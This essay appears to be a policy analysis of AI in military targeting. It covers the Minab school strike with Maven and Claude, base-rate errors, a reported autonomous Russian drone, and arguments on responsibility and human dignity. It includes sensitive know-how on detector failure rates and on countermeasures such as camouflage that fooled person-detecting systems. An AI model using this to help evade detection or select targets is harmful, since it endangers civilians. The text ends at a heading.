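On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission later put the death toll at 157. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, although many people worked on the targets at the same time.

The military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in an earlier demonstration, 20 people using Maven did targeting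 work that took 2,000 people in 2003. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, as saying that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot".

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the strike. Bloomberg described its findings from officials' accounts, which The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relay. On this account, the error passed through four stages:

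1. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. The main targeting database still listed it as military, although satellite images showed dividing walls, separate entrances and a playground.
2. An intelligence analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that had no connection to that database.
3. The order for an overwhelming opening attack shortened the time for finalising targets, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who worked on protecting civilians.
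4. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and nobody caught the mistake.

At the last stage, the staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. The West Point experiment could not measure this kind of error. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. But after the strike it built tools that look for inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed.

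Much about the AI's role in the Minab strike is still uncertain. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). On 23 October, retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision. The public reports do not show that an AI system chose the school by itself, or that the military would have spared it without Maven, since the old database already listed it as a target. Former officials blamed people for the outdated data. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, but that finding does not establish the software's role.

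More accurate image recognition might not have helped either. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time, but the known failure at Minab was a wrong database entry. A second reviewer who consulted the same entry would probably have approved the strike too. To catch the mistake, someone had to look at recent images, find the analyst's note or search the internet, where the school had its own website. An extra hour would have helped only if reviewers had spent it on one of these checks.

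### More targets than people can review

Ukraine's Avengers software searches video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about 71 an hour around the clock, according to the Cipher Brief. People still confirm the targets and decide where to use scarce ammunition. If each check took four minutes, checking them all would take 20 analysts working 40 hours a week. But Ukrainian front-line units have only 50 to 60% of the soldiers they should have, and one brigade reportedly lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week.

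The Cipher Brief asks when human validation under such pressure stops being a real check. It does not report how often Ukrainian analysts miss mistakes, so its figures show that the workload is heavy but not that review has failed. Many of the assets that Avengers identifies will never become targets, because Ukraine lacks the ammunition to attack them all. Analysts can therefore spend their time on the ones that someone intends to attack. The sample cap allows this, since it requires approval for an attack but not for a mark on an image.

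Ukraine makes the usual exception for air defence. Its Octopus interceptor can destroy an incoming drone without waiting for human approval, according to the Cipher Brief. None of the evidence on automation bias counts against this exception.

Generating many more targets can also harm civilians, even when every target is lawful. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany point out that the law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and that armies have always left many alone because they could not find or attack them all. In one example, a human process finds 100 targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day, which is more than 180 times as many over a year. Each strike may kill some bystanders and still be proportionate, so even a supervisor who made no mistakes would approve them all.

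Shereshevsky suggests presuming an AI-assisted strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. He admits that his argument is theoretical and that armies bent on destruction might cause as much of it without AI. But even if supervisors caught every error, that would not prevent such destruction, so a cap on autonomy would need a separate limit on the harm or the number of strikes.

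### When a supervisor can help

The West Point experiment gave participants better conditions than many real operators have. They had practised the task, they could compare the aircraft with a guide, and no superior pressed them to agree with the advice. They also had to answer before they saw the advice, whereas a targeting screen usually shows the software's choice first. A cap could copy the experiment by requiring the operator to look at the video and record what she sees before the software shows its label. If she wrote "man with a pipe" and the software's label was "fighter", she would then notice the disagreement.

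To catch a mistake, an operator would also need information that the software had not selected. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a pattern in which AI decides which options reach a commander before the commander weighs them. An operator who sees only the building that the software highlighted cannot question the buildings and reports that it left out. At Minab, the useful information was in a separate system. A reviewer whose only job was to look for evidence against the strike, with access to other databases and recent images, would have had a much better chance of finding it.

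Training probably helps, but the experiments provide little evidence about what kind. The cadets had more practice at military tasks and knew more about AI, and the study cannot separate the effects of the two. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had completed extensive testing. That is sensible if the army tells its operators the truth about the testing. An operator who hears that a hurriedly fielded system is reliable will trust it more, and a more disciplined operator may follow this bad information more faithfully.

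Commanders largely decide how many targets there are and how much time operators have to check each one. At Minab, they needed to allow more time per target or set fewer targets for the first day, and either would have slowed the opening attack. Human Rights Watch argues, much as the ICRC does about fast weapons, that an army cannot excuse poor checks with time pressure it created. This argument is fair for a planned bombing campaign, but not for a ship under missile attack. Operators also need to be able to refuse without harming their careers.

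The Cipher Brief recommends treating approval rates near 100% under heavy workload as a warning sign. They are useful for that, but they are a poor measure of how well someone supervises. If 95% of a system's proposals are correct, an excellent supervisor approves about 95% of them, and so does one who rejects every twentieth proposal without looking. Armies could learn more by secretly adding proposals they know to be wrong and cancelling any that the supervisor approves before they reach a weapon. Airports run a similar test when they insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans. Commanders would then know what share of the machine's mistakes a supervisor catches.

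## Whether machines can recognise who is protected

The number of mistakes a supervisor has to catch depends on what the software has to identify. Detecting a tank is easier than detecting a person, and detecting a person is far easier than determining whether it is lawful to attack them. A high score on detecting tanks is therefore weak evidence that the software can recognise who is protected.

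### From tanks to legal status

A tank has a distinctive shape and a hot engine, and few civilian objects look like it. It is also a military objective by nature, so its status is unlikely to change while a drone is on its way. Once software has correctly identified a tank, there is little doubt about the tank's legal status, but there may be considerable doubt about whether it can lawfully be attacked if a family is sheltering behind it.

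Software can also learn to detect people, even when they crouch, lie down, wrap themselves in blankets or stand half hidden in doorways. But detecting a person does not show whether they are protected. An attacker has to know this, and it may depend on the person's intentions, their job or what they did five minutes ago, none of which has a fixed appearance.

More training images would not necessarily solve this. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey point out in Asia Times (2026) that data from armed conflicts is hard to get and almost always insufficient for human situations that keep changing. They also argue that technical accuracy is not the same as lawfulness. Even with perfect data, software could recognise every rifle in a district where shepherds carry rifles and still fail to identify whom an army may lawfully attack.

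The ICRC breaks a weapon's performance into four parts. The target profile has to describe a military objective, the sensor has to pick up the right features, the software has to match them correctly to the profile, and the munition has to hit what the software selected. A manufacturer who advertises 95% accuracy may be describing only one of these parts. If each part worked 95% of the time and the failures were independent, all four would work together only about 81% of the time.

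### Six hard cases

| Case | What a camera might record | What the attacker has to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A wounded fighter | A warm body on the ground with a rifle beside it | Whether he is still fighting or his wounds have left him defenceless |
| A soldier surrendering to a drone | A man lowering a rifle and lifting his arms | Whether he is clearly expressing an intention to surrender |
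| A medic who has covered his emblem | A uniformed soldier with a bag, perhaps armed | Whether he does only medical work |
| An armed civilian guard | A man with a rifle outside a warehouse | What he is guarding, and against whom |
| A child carrying ammunition | A small figure with a box | What is in the box and where it is going |
| A bus that carried troops an hour ago | A bus | Who is using it now, and whether the enemy means to use it again |

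The ICRC notes that a wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently because of pain or move towards the enemy's lines to get help. A healthy soldier may look similar when he lies down to aim, waves to his comrades or moves towards those lines to attack.

Surrender can also be hard for a machine to recognise. The ICRC warns that a soldier who puts down his weapon and raises his hands may look to a sensor much like one who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. A human can sometimes resolve the doubt by communicating with the soldier. In May 2023, according to the Wall Street Journal, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to the Ukrainian drones attacking him that he wanted to give up. The crew stopped the attack, dropped a note telling him to follow a drone, and led him to their lines. This required a working video link and a crew willing to believe him.

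The law protects a medic because of his work, and the emblem only makes that protection visible. He may carry a light weapon to defend himself and his patients. If he has covered his emblem, a human who sees a few seconds of video will not be much better than software at recognising him as a medic. A human who watches long enough to see him tend one casualty after another might be.

The guard's protection depends on whether he is taking a direct part in hostilities. Under ICRC guidance from 2009, a civilian who defends a military objective against enemy attack is doing so, but one who protects property from looters is not, even though both may stand in the same place with the same rifle.

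The child's age alone does not determine whether he is protected from attack. Under the same guidance, anyone who delivers ammunition to an active firing position is taking a direct part in hostilities, and this can apply even to children too young to be lawfully recruited. Carrying ammunition between depots far from the front would normally not count, and the child's box may contain tinned food instead. Even if the law allowed an attack, an operator who realised that she was looking at a child could wait until he had put the box down and left.

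A bus looks the same from above whether it is carrying soldiers or schoolchildren. If attackers doubt whether an object that normally serves civilians is helping the enemy's military action, Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I requires them to presume that it is not. Even if a drone had followed the bus for an hour and recorded soldiers getting off, its footage could not show whether the enemy planned to use the bus again that evening.

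Better cameras would help with the wounded fighter and perhaps with the child's box, but not with the guard's instructions. A designer could give the weapon a cautious rule, such as never attacking anyone who is lying down, has raised his arms or has no visible weapon. This rule would spare many people, and software would follow it under fire, when a frightened soldier might not. But fighters would soon learn to lie down whenever they heard a drone, and their opponents would then be tempted to drop the rule. The rule also would not protect the guard or the medic, since each may be standing up and carrying a rifle.

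### When most of the people flagged are civilians

Software that classified people well could still be wrong about most of those it flagged as fighters. Suppose a hypothetical town has 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters, and a classifier finds 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 2% of the civilians. That is better than anything an army has publicly demonstrated. The classifier would flag 95 fighters and 198 of the 9,900 civilians, so only about a third of the 293 people flagged would be fighters.

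If *b* is the share of fighters in the population, *s* the share of fighters the software finds and *f* the share of civilians it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged people who are fighters is

*s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The same software does much better where there are fewer civilians:

| Civilians among 100 fighters | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Fighters as a share of those flagged |
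| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9,900 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 900 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 100 | 95 | 2 | 98% |
| 0 | 95 | 0 | 100% |

The software is the same in every row. An army could test it at a front-line position with hardly any civilians, truthfully report that 98% of its flags were right, and then use it in the town, where two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. The software could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 2,000, a fortieth of the 2% rate, if 95% of its flags in the town were to be right.

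If there is only a one-in-three chance that someone is a fighter, his status is in serious doubt, and an attacker who had only the flag would have to treat him as a civilian. A supervisor would help, but perhaps not enough. If she approved all 95 fighters and rejected 80% of the civilians, about 40 civilians would remain, and three in ten of the strikes she approved would still target civilians. An army would need independent evidence about each person in a town like this, which a second look at the same image would not provide.

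Repeated scanning could flag more civilians. If the software checked everyone ten times and its errors were independent, it would flag about 1,800 civilians at least once. In practice the errors would not be independent, because the software may flag a farmer who carries pipes every day each time it scans him. That would reduce the number of civilians flagged but concentrate the danger on people like him.

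GIGA (2026), a policy paper from a research institute in Hamburg, similarly distinguishes between demilitarised zones, front lines and cities. According to the paper, autonomous systems are likely to have the fewest problems in demilitarised zones, where targets should be easier to identify because there are no civilians, and the most in cities.

Even the last row of the table overstates how well the software would separate lawful targets from protected people. The software in the example only classifies people as fighters or not, so it can't distinguish active fighters from those who have surrendered or collapsed, whom the law protects. If ten of the 100 were *hors de combat*, it would flag nine or ten of them.

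### Snow, odd angles and a cardboard box

Armies publish little about how often their systems make mistakes. No public trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well a fielded weapon distinguishes protected persons from lawful targets, or how camouflage, weather or terrain affects its accuracy. The available figures are mostly older and concern easier tasks.

Military Times's figure of about 60% for Maven resembles one that Bloomberg reported in 2024 from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers there could correctly identify a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The software has probably improved since, but tanks should be among the easiest things for it to recognise.

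An unfamiliar viewpoint can reduce accuracy as much as bad weather. In 2021 Defense One described an experimental US Air Force program that had learned to recognise a missile from images taken at an oblique angle. When testers gave it images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, although it indicated 90% confidence. An operator who relied on the confidence score would have had no warning that the program was usually wrong.

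The best-known camouflage test, which Paul Scharre recounts in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), involved US Marines and a person-detecting system from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent days training the system on Marines walking around. Eight Marines then tried to reach it unseen, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree.

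Modern image recognition might well detect the box, but the ICRC argues that hacking, false signals and other countermeasures make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Civilians may use countermeasures too. According to the Slovenian report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia now hang slanted plastic sheets over gas tanks so that drones will not recognise their shape. Nobody has published evidence of whether this works.

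Humans make mistakes on such tasks too, as the Australian cadets did with the oddly shaped camera. The older test results show that machines can fail badly, but they don't show that a person given the same picture would always do better.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that human operators had sent the drone to the station but software picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

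The deaths are not in dispute, and the newspaper independently confirmed part of the technical account. Ukrainian officials showed its reporters the debris of two Russian drones that had not detonated. The reporters photographed a small computer inside each, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its Jetson Orin model. But Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the newspaper's article.

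Ukrainian officials and the experts who examined the wreckage say that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that the fatal one flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. They also say that the computer was not encrypted, so they could see stored images of the terrain and code showing which objects the drone had been trained to attack.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone without an antenna might be following a programmed route to fixed coordinates. The Nvidia computer does not prove much by itself either. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes another Russian drone, the V2U, which carries the same model of computer and navigates without satellites by comparing camera images with stored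 photographs of the terrain.

The code is the best evidence that the drone chose its own target, and only the Ukrainian side is known to have examined it. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in how the story is told, but it would also want to know how these drones work so it can stop them. The account is probably right. Independent experts could test it by examining a copy of the code and running it on video of petrol stations.

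The claim has become stronger as other outlets have repeated it. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, told the New York Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) made roughly the same claim and attributed it to experts. The Slovenian report, relying on an Austrian newspaper, called it the first documented case in the world.

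The term "fully autonomous" also needs qualifying, because people chose the petrol station and the software is thought to have chosen only what to hit there. That leaves more to the software than terminal guidance does, but much less than sending a drone to search a whole city for targets.

This attack provides little evidence about whether machines can recognise protected persons, because the drone was apparently searching for tanks of gas, not people. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has aimed these drones at pumps and propane tanks as well as at military recruitment centres. Unless the petrol station was in military use, it was a civilian object, and the people who chose it had already ignored the rule of distinction. An accurate hit on the tank could have killed even more people. Of the ICRC's four parts, the profile was wrong from the start, and the munition then missed.

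### Other claims of full autonomy

A Ukrainian test reportedly went further. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a drone company, told New Scientist in June 2026 that ten quadcopters had attacked on their own about two years earlier. According to a Lithuanian account, Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), they flew three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut, then switched to a "Terminator mode" to search for targets and attack them. Nobody had a video link. Drones with human pilots later found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck.

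No recording shows the quadcopters striking anyone. Kokhanovskyy did not take part in the test, the military unit has not been named, and the Ukrainian defence ministry did not answer questions about it. Soldiers died near Bakhmut from many causes, so nobody can tell from the bodies alone which weapon killed them. Tom's Hardware nevertheless presented the killings as fact, while Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) added "if true".

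Even if the story is entirely accurate, the drones did not recognise who was protected. Kokhanovskyy said everything they found in the area would be destroyed. A wounded soldier, a medic or a farmer would have been killed too, and nobody would have known because there was no video.

There is better evidence that Ukraine is now experimenting with systems that select targets independently. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister, has said that the armed forces are testing them in Crimea, and Meduza notes that no deaths have been reported. Defence companies told New Scientist that Ukraine currently forbids AI to make the final attack. This ban is hard to reconcile with the Cipher Brief's description of the Octopus interceptor, unless it exempts targets without people on board.

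Many other "AI drones" automate only navigation. The Hornet, an American design that Ukraine uses, can "apparently" pilot itself over occupied territory, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

The public evidence is weaker for Gaza and Sudan. GIGA states that autonomous weapons deployed in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants in cities. But its list of example systems includes none for Gaza or Sudan, and it marks the two it lists for Ukraine, the Switchblade and the Shahed-136, as having a human in the loop. The best-documented AI systems in Gaza, Lavender and The Gospel, recommended targets to people. An army may have used an autonomous weapon in Gaza or Sudan without anyone reporting it, but GIGA's paper does not show that this happened, and it gives no error rates for any of these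 systems.

### A trial that could settle the comparison

A cap adds a supervisor to the machine, so the fair comparison is between the machine alone and the same machine with a trained supervisor.

In a test on recorded images, a machine acting alone could never make fewer wrong strikes than the same machine under a supervisor, who can only refuse its proposals. The machine alone could do better in real time, because checking causes delays, or if armies set software to propose targets on weaker evidence when they expect a human to filter them. A useful trial would therefore have to be a live exercise, with simulated weapons and real delays.

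Organisers could test the software on a training ground, with volunteers playing fighters, farmers, guards, medics and wounded soldiers. Each volunteer would carry a sealed card stating his role, so the organisers would know who was really surrendering. An independent body should choose the situations and keep them secret from the manufacturer. The situations would need to include night, rain, smoke and a landscape missing from the training data, and the body would need to pay a team to try to fool the software. The mix of people should match the place where the army means to use the weapon, for the reason shown in the example of the town of 10,000.

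Organisers could take situations from *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), published in June 2026 by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Its scenarios, developed in consultation with military, legal and technical experts, cover autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, in wars between states and in civil wars. There are 43 scenarios, each with detailed questions about the law (UNIDIR, *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, 2026). Governments can also use them to train legal advisers or to see where their own rules of engagement fail.

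The compendium deliberately gives no answers, so the organisers would have to write their own, and lawyers would dispute some of them. An earlier UNIDIR study found that many disagreements about autonomous weapons come from much older disagreements about the law, such as over what a white flag means. If a panel of lawyers from several countries could not agree on an encounter, the organisers should report it separately and not count it as anyone's error.

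They would also need many encounters. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the machine alone wrongly attacks protected persons in 2% of its strikes and that supervision changes this to 1.5%. A trial with separate supervised and unsupervised groups would need about 11,000 strikes in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Rare cases, such as surrender, need enough encounters of their own, because a weapon could kill every surrendering soldier and still have a low average error rate if few people surrendered. Even if a machine met 300 surrendering soldiers and attacked none, its true error rate in such cases could still be as high as 1%.

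The trial should count missed lawful targets too, since a weapon that never fires makes no wrong strikes. Some experts quoted by Kramer argue that AI-guided weapons are safer than unguided bombs and shells, which cannot detect what they will hit. If an army would use artillery when a supervised drone was too slow, the trial should include artillery as a third option. Even if the machine performed best, the army would have to repeat the trial after an update or a move from open steppe to a city.

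## Whether responsibility and respect require a human decision

Suppose someone ran that trial and the drone attacked the same number of protected persons alone as it did under a trained supervisor. Supervision would then save nobody, and a cap would need a different justification. Its supporters argue that somebody must answer for every killing, and that killing a person without a human decision wrongs him even if the law allows the attack.

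### Who answers for a death

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons would leave nobody responsible for some of the deaths they cause. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can fight a war justly only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The designers are not responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limits, because a machine that learns and chooses for itself will do things they could not predict.
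3. The commander is not responsible, because his orders did not determine whom the machine attacked.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it in any sense that matters.

Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons. He compares them to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control fully but are too young to be held responsible. Philosophers call this problem a responsibility gap.

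He had in mind machines far more independent than the drone over the village. If the drone's software no longer changes, and testers have found that it mistakes 2% of civilians for fighters, a commander who releases it over a busy market knows roughly what will happen. The commander chooses that risk, even without choosing the victims, and can fairly be held responsible for it. A designer who hid a bad test result can be held responsible too. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, set aside the question of responsibility but list legal scholars who would place it on commanders, on developers or on the state. Rebecca Crootof, for instance, has proposed a regime of "war torts", modelled on the civil law under which people pay for harm they cause.

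Responsibility is hard to assign when everyone has been careful. Suppose the testing was honest and the commander chose a quiet area, but the drone still killed a farmer. Nobody seems to be to blame, but the same can happen when people make every decision, as with the Kabul strike, in which the inspector general found no violation of the law of war. If a just war required a guilty individual behind every wrongful death, hardly any war could be just, whatever the weapons. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, defends some autonomous weapons and argues that what matters is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly. A drone that protected the soldiers who sent it by putting villagers in greater danger could fail that test, even if the total number of deaths stayed the same.

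Sparrow's argument is much stronger against a weapon that keeps learning during its mission, because no commander can know the error rate of software that has changed since it was tested. For other weapons, it supports a rule that a named person must authorise each use, know how often the weapon errs, and explain what went wrong when it does. An army could follow that rule without anyone approving individual strikes.

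### Tracking and tracing

According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, the British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on the country's weapons. The United States has complained that the phrase is vague and subjective. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make it precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with two conditions:

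- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts around it that bear on those reasons.
- *Tracing*: at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do, and understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does.

Both conditions adapt a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it is their own and responds to reasons. A sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp is not responsible, because he would have done it even if he had a good reason not to.

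Suppose a commander wants to stop trucks that carry ammunition but would rather let them pass than hit an ambulance. A drone that breaks off its attack when an ambulance joins the convoy tracks his reasons, even if nobody is watching. If he also knows how often it fails to detect ambulances and accepts that he must answer for those failures, its actions trace back to him. The drone then meets both conditions, although no human has approved a strike. Liu and Xu likewise write that people can remain responsible without direct and constant operational control.

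A human's approval does not guarantee that the system responds to human reasons, or that a strike can be traced to someone who understood how the system works. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name has no time to form reasons for the system to respond to. If she doesn't know how the software chose the name, she lacks the understanding that the second condition requires, even though she approved the strike.

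Liu and Xu nevertheless want humans to make the final decision when armies use autonomous weapons, because of the size of the risk. They would let AI do data entry by itself and make shopping suggestions under supervision, but in surgery and the use of weapons it would only assist people. This principle is sensible, but it does not follow from tracking and tracing.

Tracking may still require a human in particular cases. A commander may want to spare the armed guard outside a warehouse because he is protecting food from looters. A camera cannot show the guard's instructions, so the drone cannot respond to that reason, but an officer could telephone the aid agency that employs the guard. The tie in the trial does not rule this out, because a drone could misjudge guards and still tie by doing better at night or in smoke.

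### Blame for the nearest person

A cap can also create a problem of responsibility. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the human closest to an automated system tends to take the blame when it fails. She argues that the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

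One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that height, had a few minutes to work out what was happening. They made serious errors, but the designers and the airline had made such errors likely.

The operator who had to hurry her checks in the earlier worked example is in a similar position. The records would show that she approved every wrong strike, but they might not show that her commander set the pace or that her screen displayed only a label and a score. An on-the-loop operator could be blamed for failing to press a button within twelve seconds. If governments adopted a cap mainly to ensure that somebody was responsible, that person could have less power over the outcome than anyone else involved.

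Elish's warning is a reason to record how much time the operator had, what she saw and who set her workload. If she could not have checked a strike properly, the officer who arranged the work that way should answer for it. The warning is not a reason to remove the operator, since she may still catch some mistakes.

### Dying without anyone's decision

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds of human dignity. He argued that a person facing one becomes "an object that has to be destroyed", with no chance of appealing to the humanity of whoever is on the other side. He held that the right to life includes a right to a dignified life, and that taking a life requires a human being to deliberate. The philosopher Peter Asaro reached a similar conclusion by arguing that human judgement is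 part of what makes a system of justice just, so people cannot delegate justice to an automated process, however accurate.

Neither argument depends on error rates, so both would still apply if humans and machines made mistakes equally often. But much of ordinary warfare involves no deliberation about the individual victim either. A gun crew fires at a map reference 20 kilometres away and never learns who was there. Whoever laid a mine may have gone home years before somebody steps on it. If killing a person without anyone having thought about him violates his dignity, artillery has done so on an enormous scale, and few opponents of autonomous weapons want to ban artillery.

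Supporters of the dignity argument can accept the comparison with mines and condemn both weapons. They can also say that an artillery officer at least decides to attack a particular place at a particular moment, and could hold back. But an officer who releases a drone over one square kilometre for half an hour also decides on a place and a time. Shany and Shereshevsky likewise find it unclear how programmers' decision to allow a weapon to carry out only lawful attacks differs morally from the decision of a soldier, who may himself be firing at coordinates from a distant headquarters.

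The difference between artillery and an autonomous drone therefore looks like one of degree. The drone's user decides earlier and knows less about who will die. This makes many people uneasy, but it does not establish that every strike needs a human's approval. Heyns's argument is more convincing where the law already requires a judgement about a particular person, as it does when police consider shooting someone.

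### Mercy that the law does not require

Shany and Shereshevsky try to identify what the dignity argument leaves unclear. They assume that autonomous weapons could follow the law of war as well as people do, or better, and argue that this compliance is itself a problem. The law never requires an attack, so a soldier can choose not to shoot someone he may lawfully shoot, but an autonomous weapon programmed to attack every lawful target would still attack.

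Their main example, taken from the philosopher Michael Walzer, is a story in George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have killed him but did not shoot, partly because he was a poor shot and partly because of the trousers. Orwell wrote that he had come to shoot fascists, but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature".

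Other writers explain such moments by compassion. Critics can reply that soldiers also feel anger and cruelty, and the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller insists on counting the times when a soldier without compassion deliberately kills a civilian. Shany and Shereshevsky avoid this objection by relying on human choice alone, whether it comes from pity, morality or a whim. They argue that as long as a human makes the last decision, neither the attacker nor the target has to regard the outcome as fixed, so the target can still hope to be spared.

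They attach two limits to the argument. If autonomous weapons reduced suffering dramatically, that could outweigh the loss of choice. The argument would also weaken if engineers programmed weapons not to carry out some lawful attacks, although that restraint would also be programmed. They see few signs that any state plans to build such weapons.

Even without such engineering, unsupervised weapons do not have to use all the force the law allows. Commanders often set rules of engagement that are stricter than the law, and they could give a drone the same rules, but they cannot foresee cases like the man with the trousers. An army could also program its drones to spare one lawful target in fifty at random. That might save as many lives as the soldiers' mercy did, and targets could still hope to be spared, but most people would not call it mercy. If they are right, Shany and Shereshevsky value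 the human choice itself as well as the lives it saves. That choice surely has some value, but it would be hard to justify letting many more people die to preserve it.

If autonomous weapons and people comply with the law equally well, nobody has to make that sacrifice. Shany and Shereshevsky hold that a state may use autonomous weapons only if it can make a strong case that they would improve compliance enough to compensate for the loss of humanity and dignity, so a weapon that only matched people would not meet their standard.

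However, mercy would mostly spare enemy soldiers, and the cap is meant to help protected persons. The law already forbids attacking a farmer, so he needs a correct decision more than he needs mercy. Mercy matters to protected persons mainly in two situations. An operator may call off a lawful attack because a family is nearby, even though their expected deaths would not be excessive under the proportionality rule. An operator may also wait when a soldier seems about to surrender but has not clearly done so. Mercy would also help a child who is carrying ammunition to a firing position and may have temporarily lost protection from attack.

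Shany and Shereshevsky count both in-the-loop and on-the-loop supervision as human control. Orwell's story suggests a difference between them. He spared a man by doing nothing, which would work only if the weapon had to wait for human approval, as it does under in-the-loop supervision.

The argument also provides little basis for objecting to targeting software. In Shany and Shereshevsky's view, an officer who defers to a recommendation has still chosen to defer and could have refused, just as soldiers under heavy pressure remain criminally responsible for what they do. They stress that such software raises other serious concerns about accuracy. But if a formal power to refuse is enough, an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds meets their standard, which gives the person on the list little protection.

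### Public conscience as a source of law

Some opponents of autonomous weapons argue that these moral objections already have force under existing law. They rely on the Martens clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Under the clause, people remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where treaties contain no rule. Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I repeats it.

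Lawyers disagree about how much the clause can do. Some read it only as a reminder that whatever a treaty does not forbid is not automatically allowed. Others think it can fill a gap with a new prohibition. Shany and Shereshevsky think this bolder reading could support a requirement of human control, but they see two risks. Powerful states may ignore such a rule, as they largely ignored the ICRC's 2009 argument, based on general principles, that soldiers should capture an enemy instead of killing him where they can. Reading "humanity" broadly may also lead others to read "military necessity" just as broadly, for example to justify refusing consent to relief operations. Shany and Shereshevsky would prefer states to agree on a specific rule.

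Until then, they see more promise in human rights law. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, has said that states should not develop and use autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement unless they have established that this use respects the right to life. Shany and Heyns were both members of the committee at the time. In wartime the law of war normally takes priority because it is more specific. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that it does not address whether a machine may decide to kill, so human rights law can fill the gap, as it has begun to do for privacy. They admit that states may not accept this and that the committee raised questions without settling them. If stronger reasons can override the right, the fact that a machine was clearly safer would override it too.

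### What people in nine countries think

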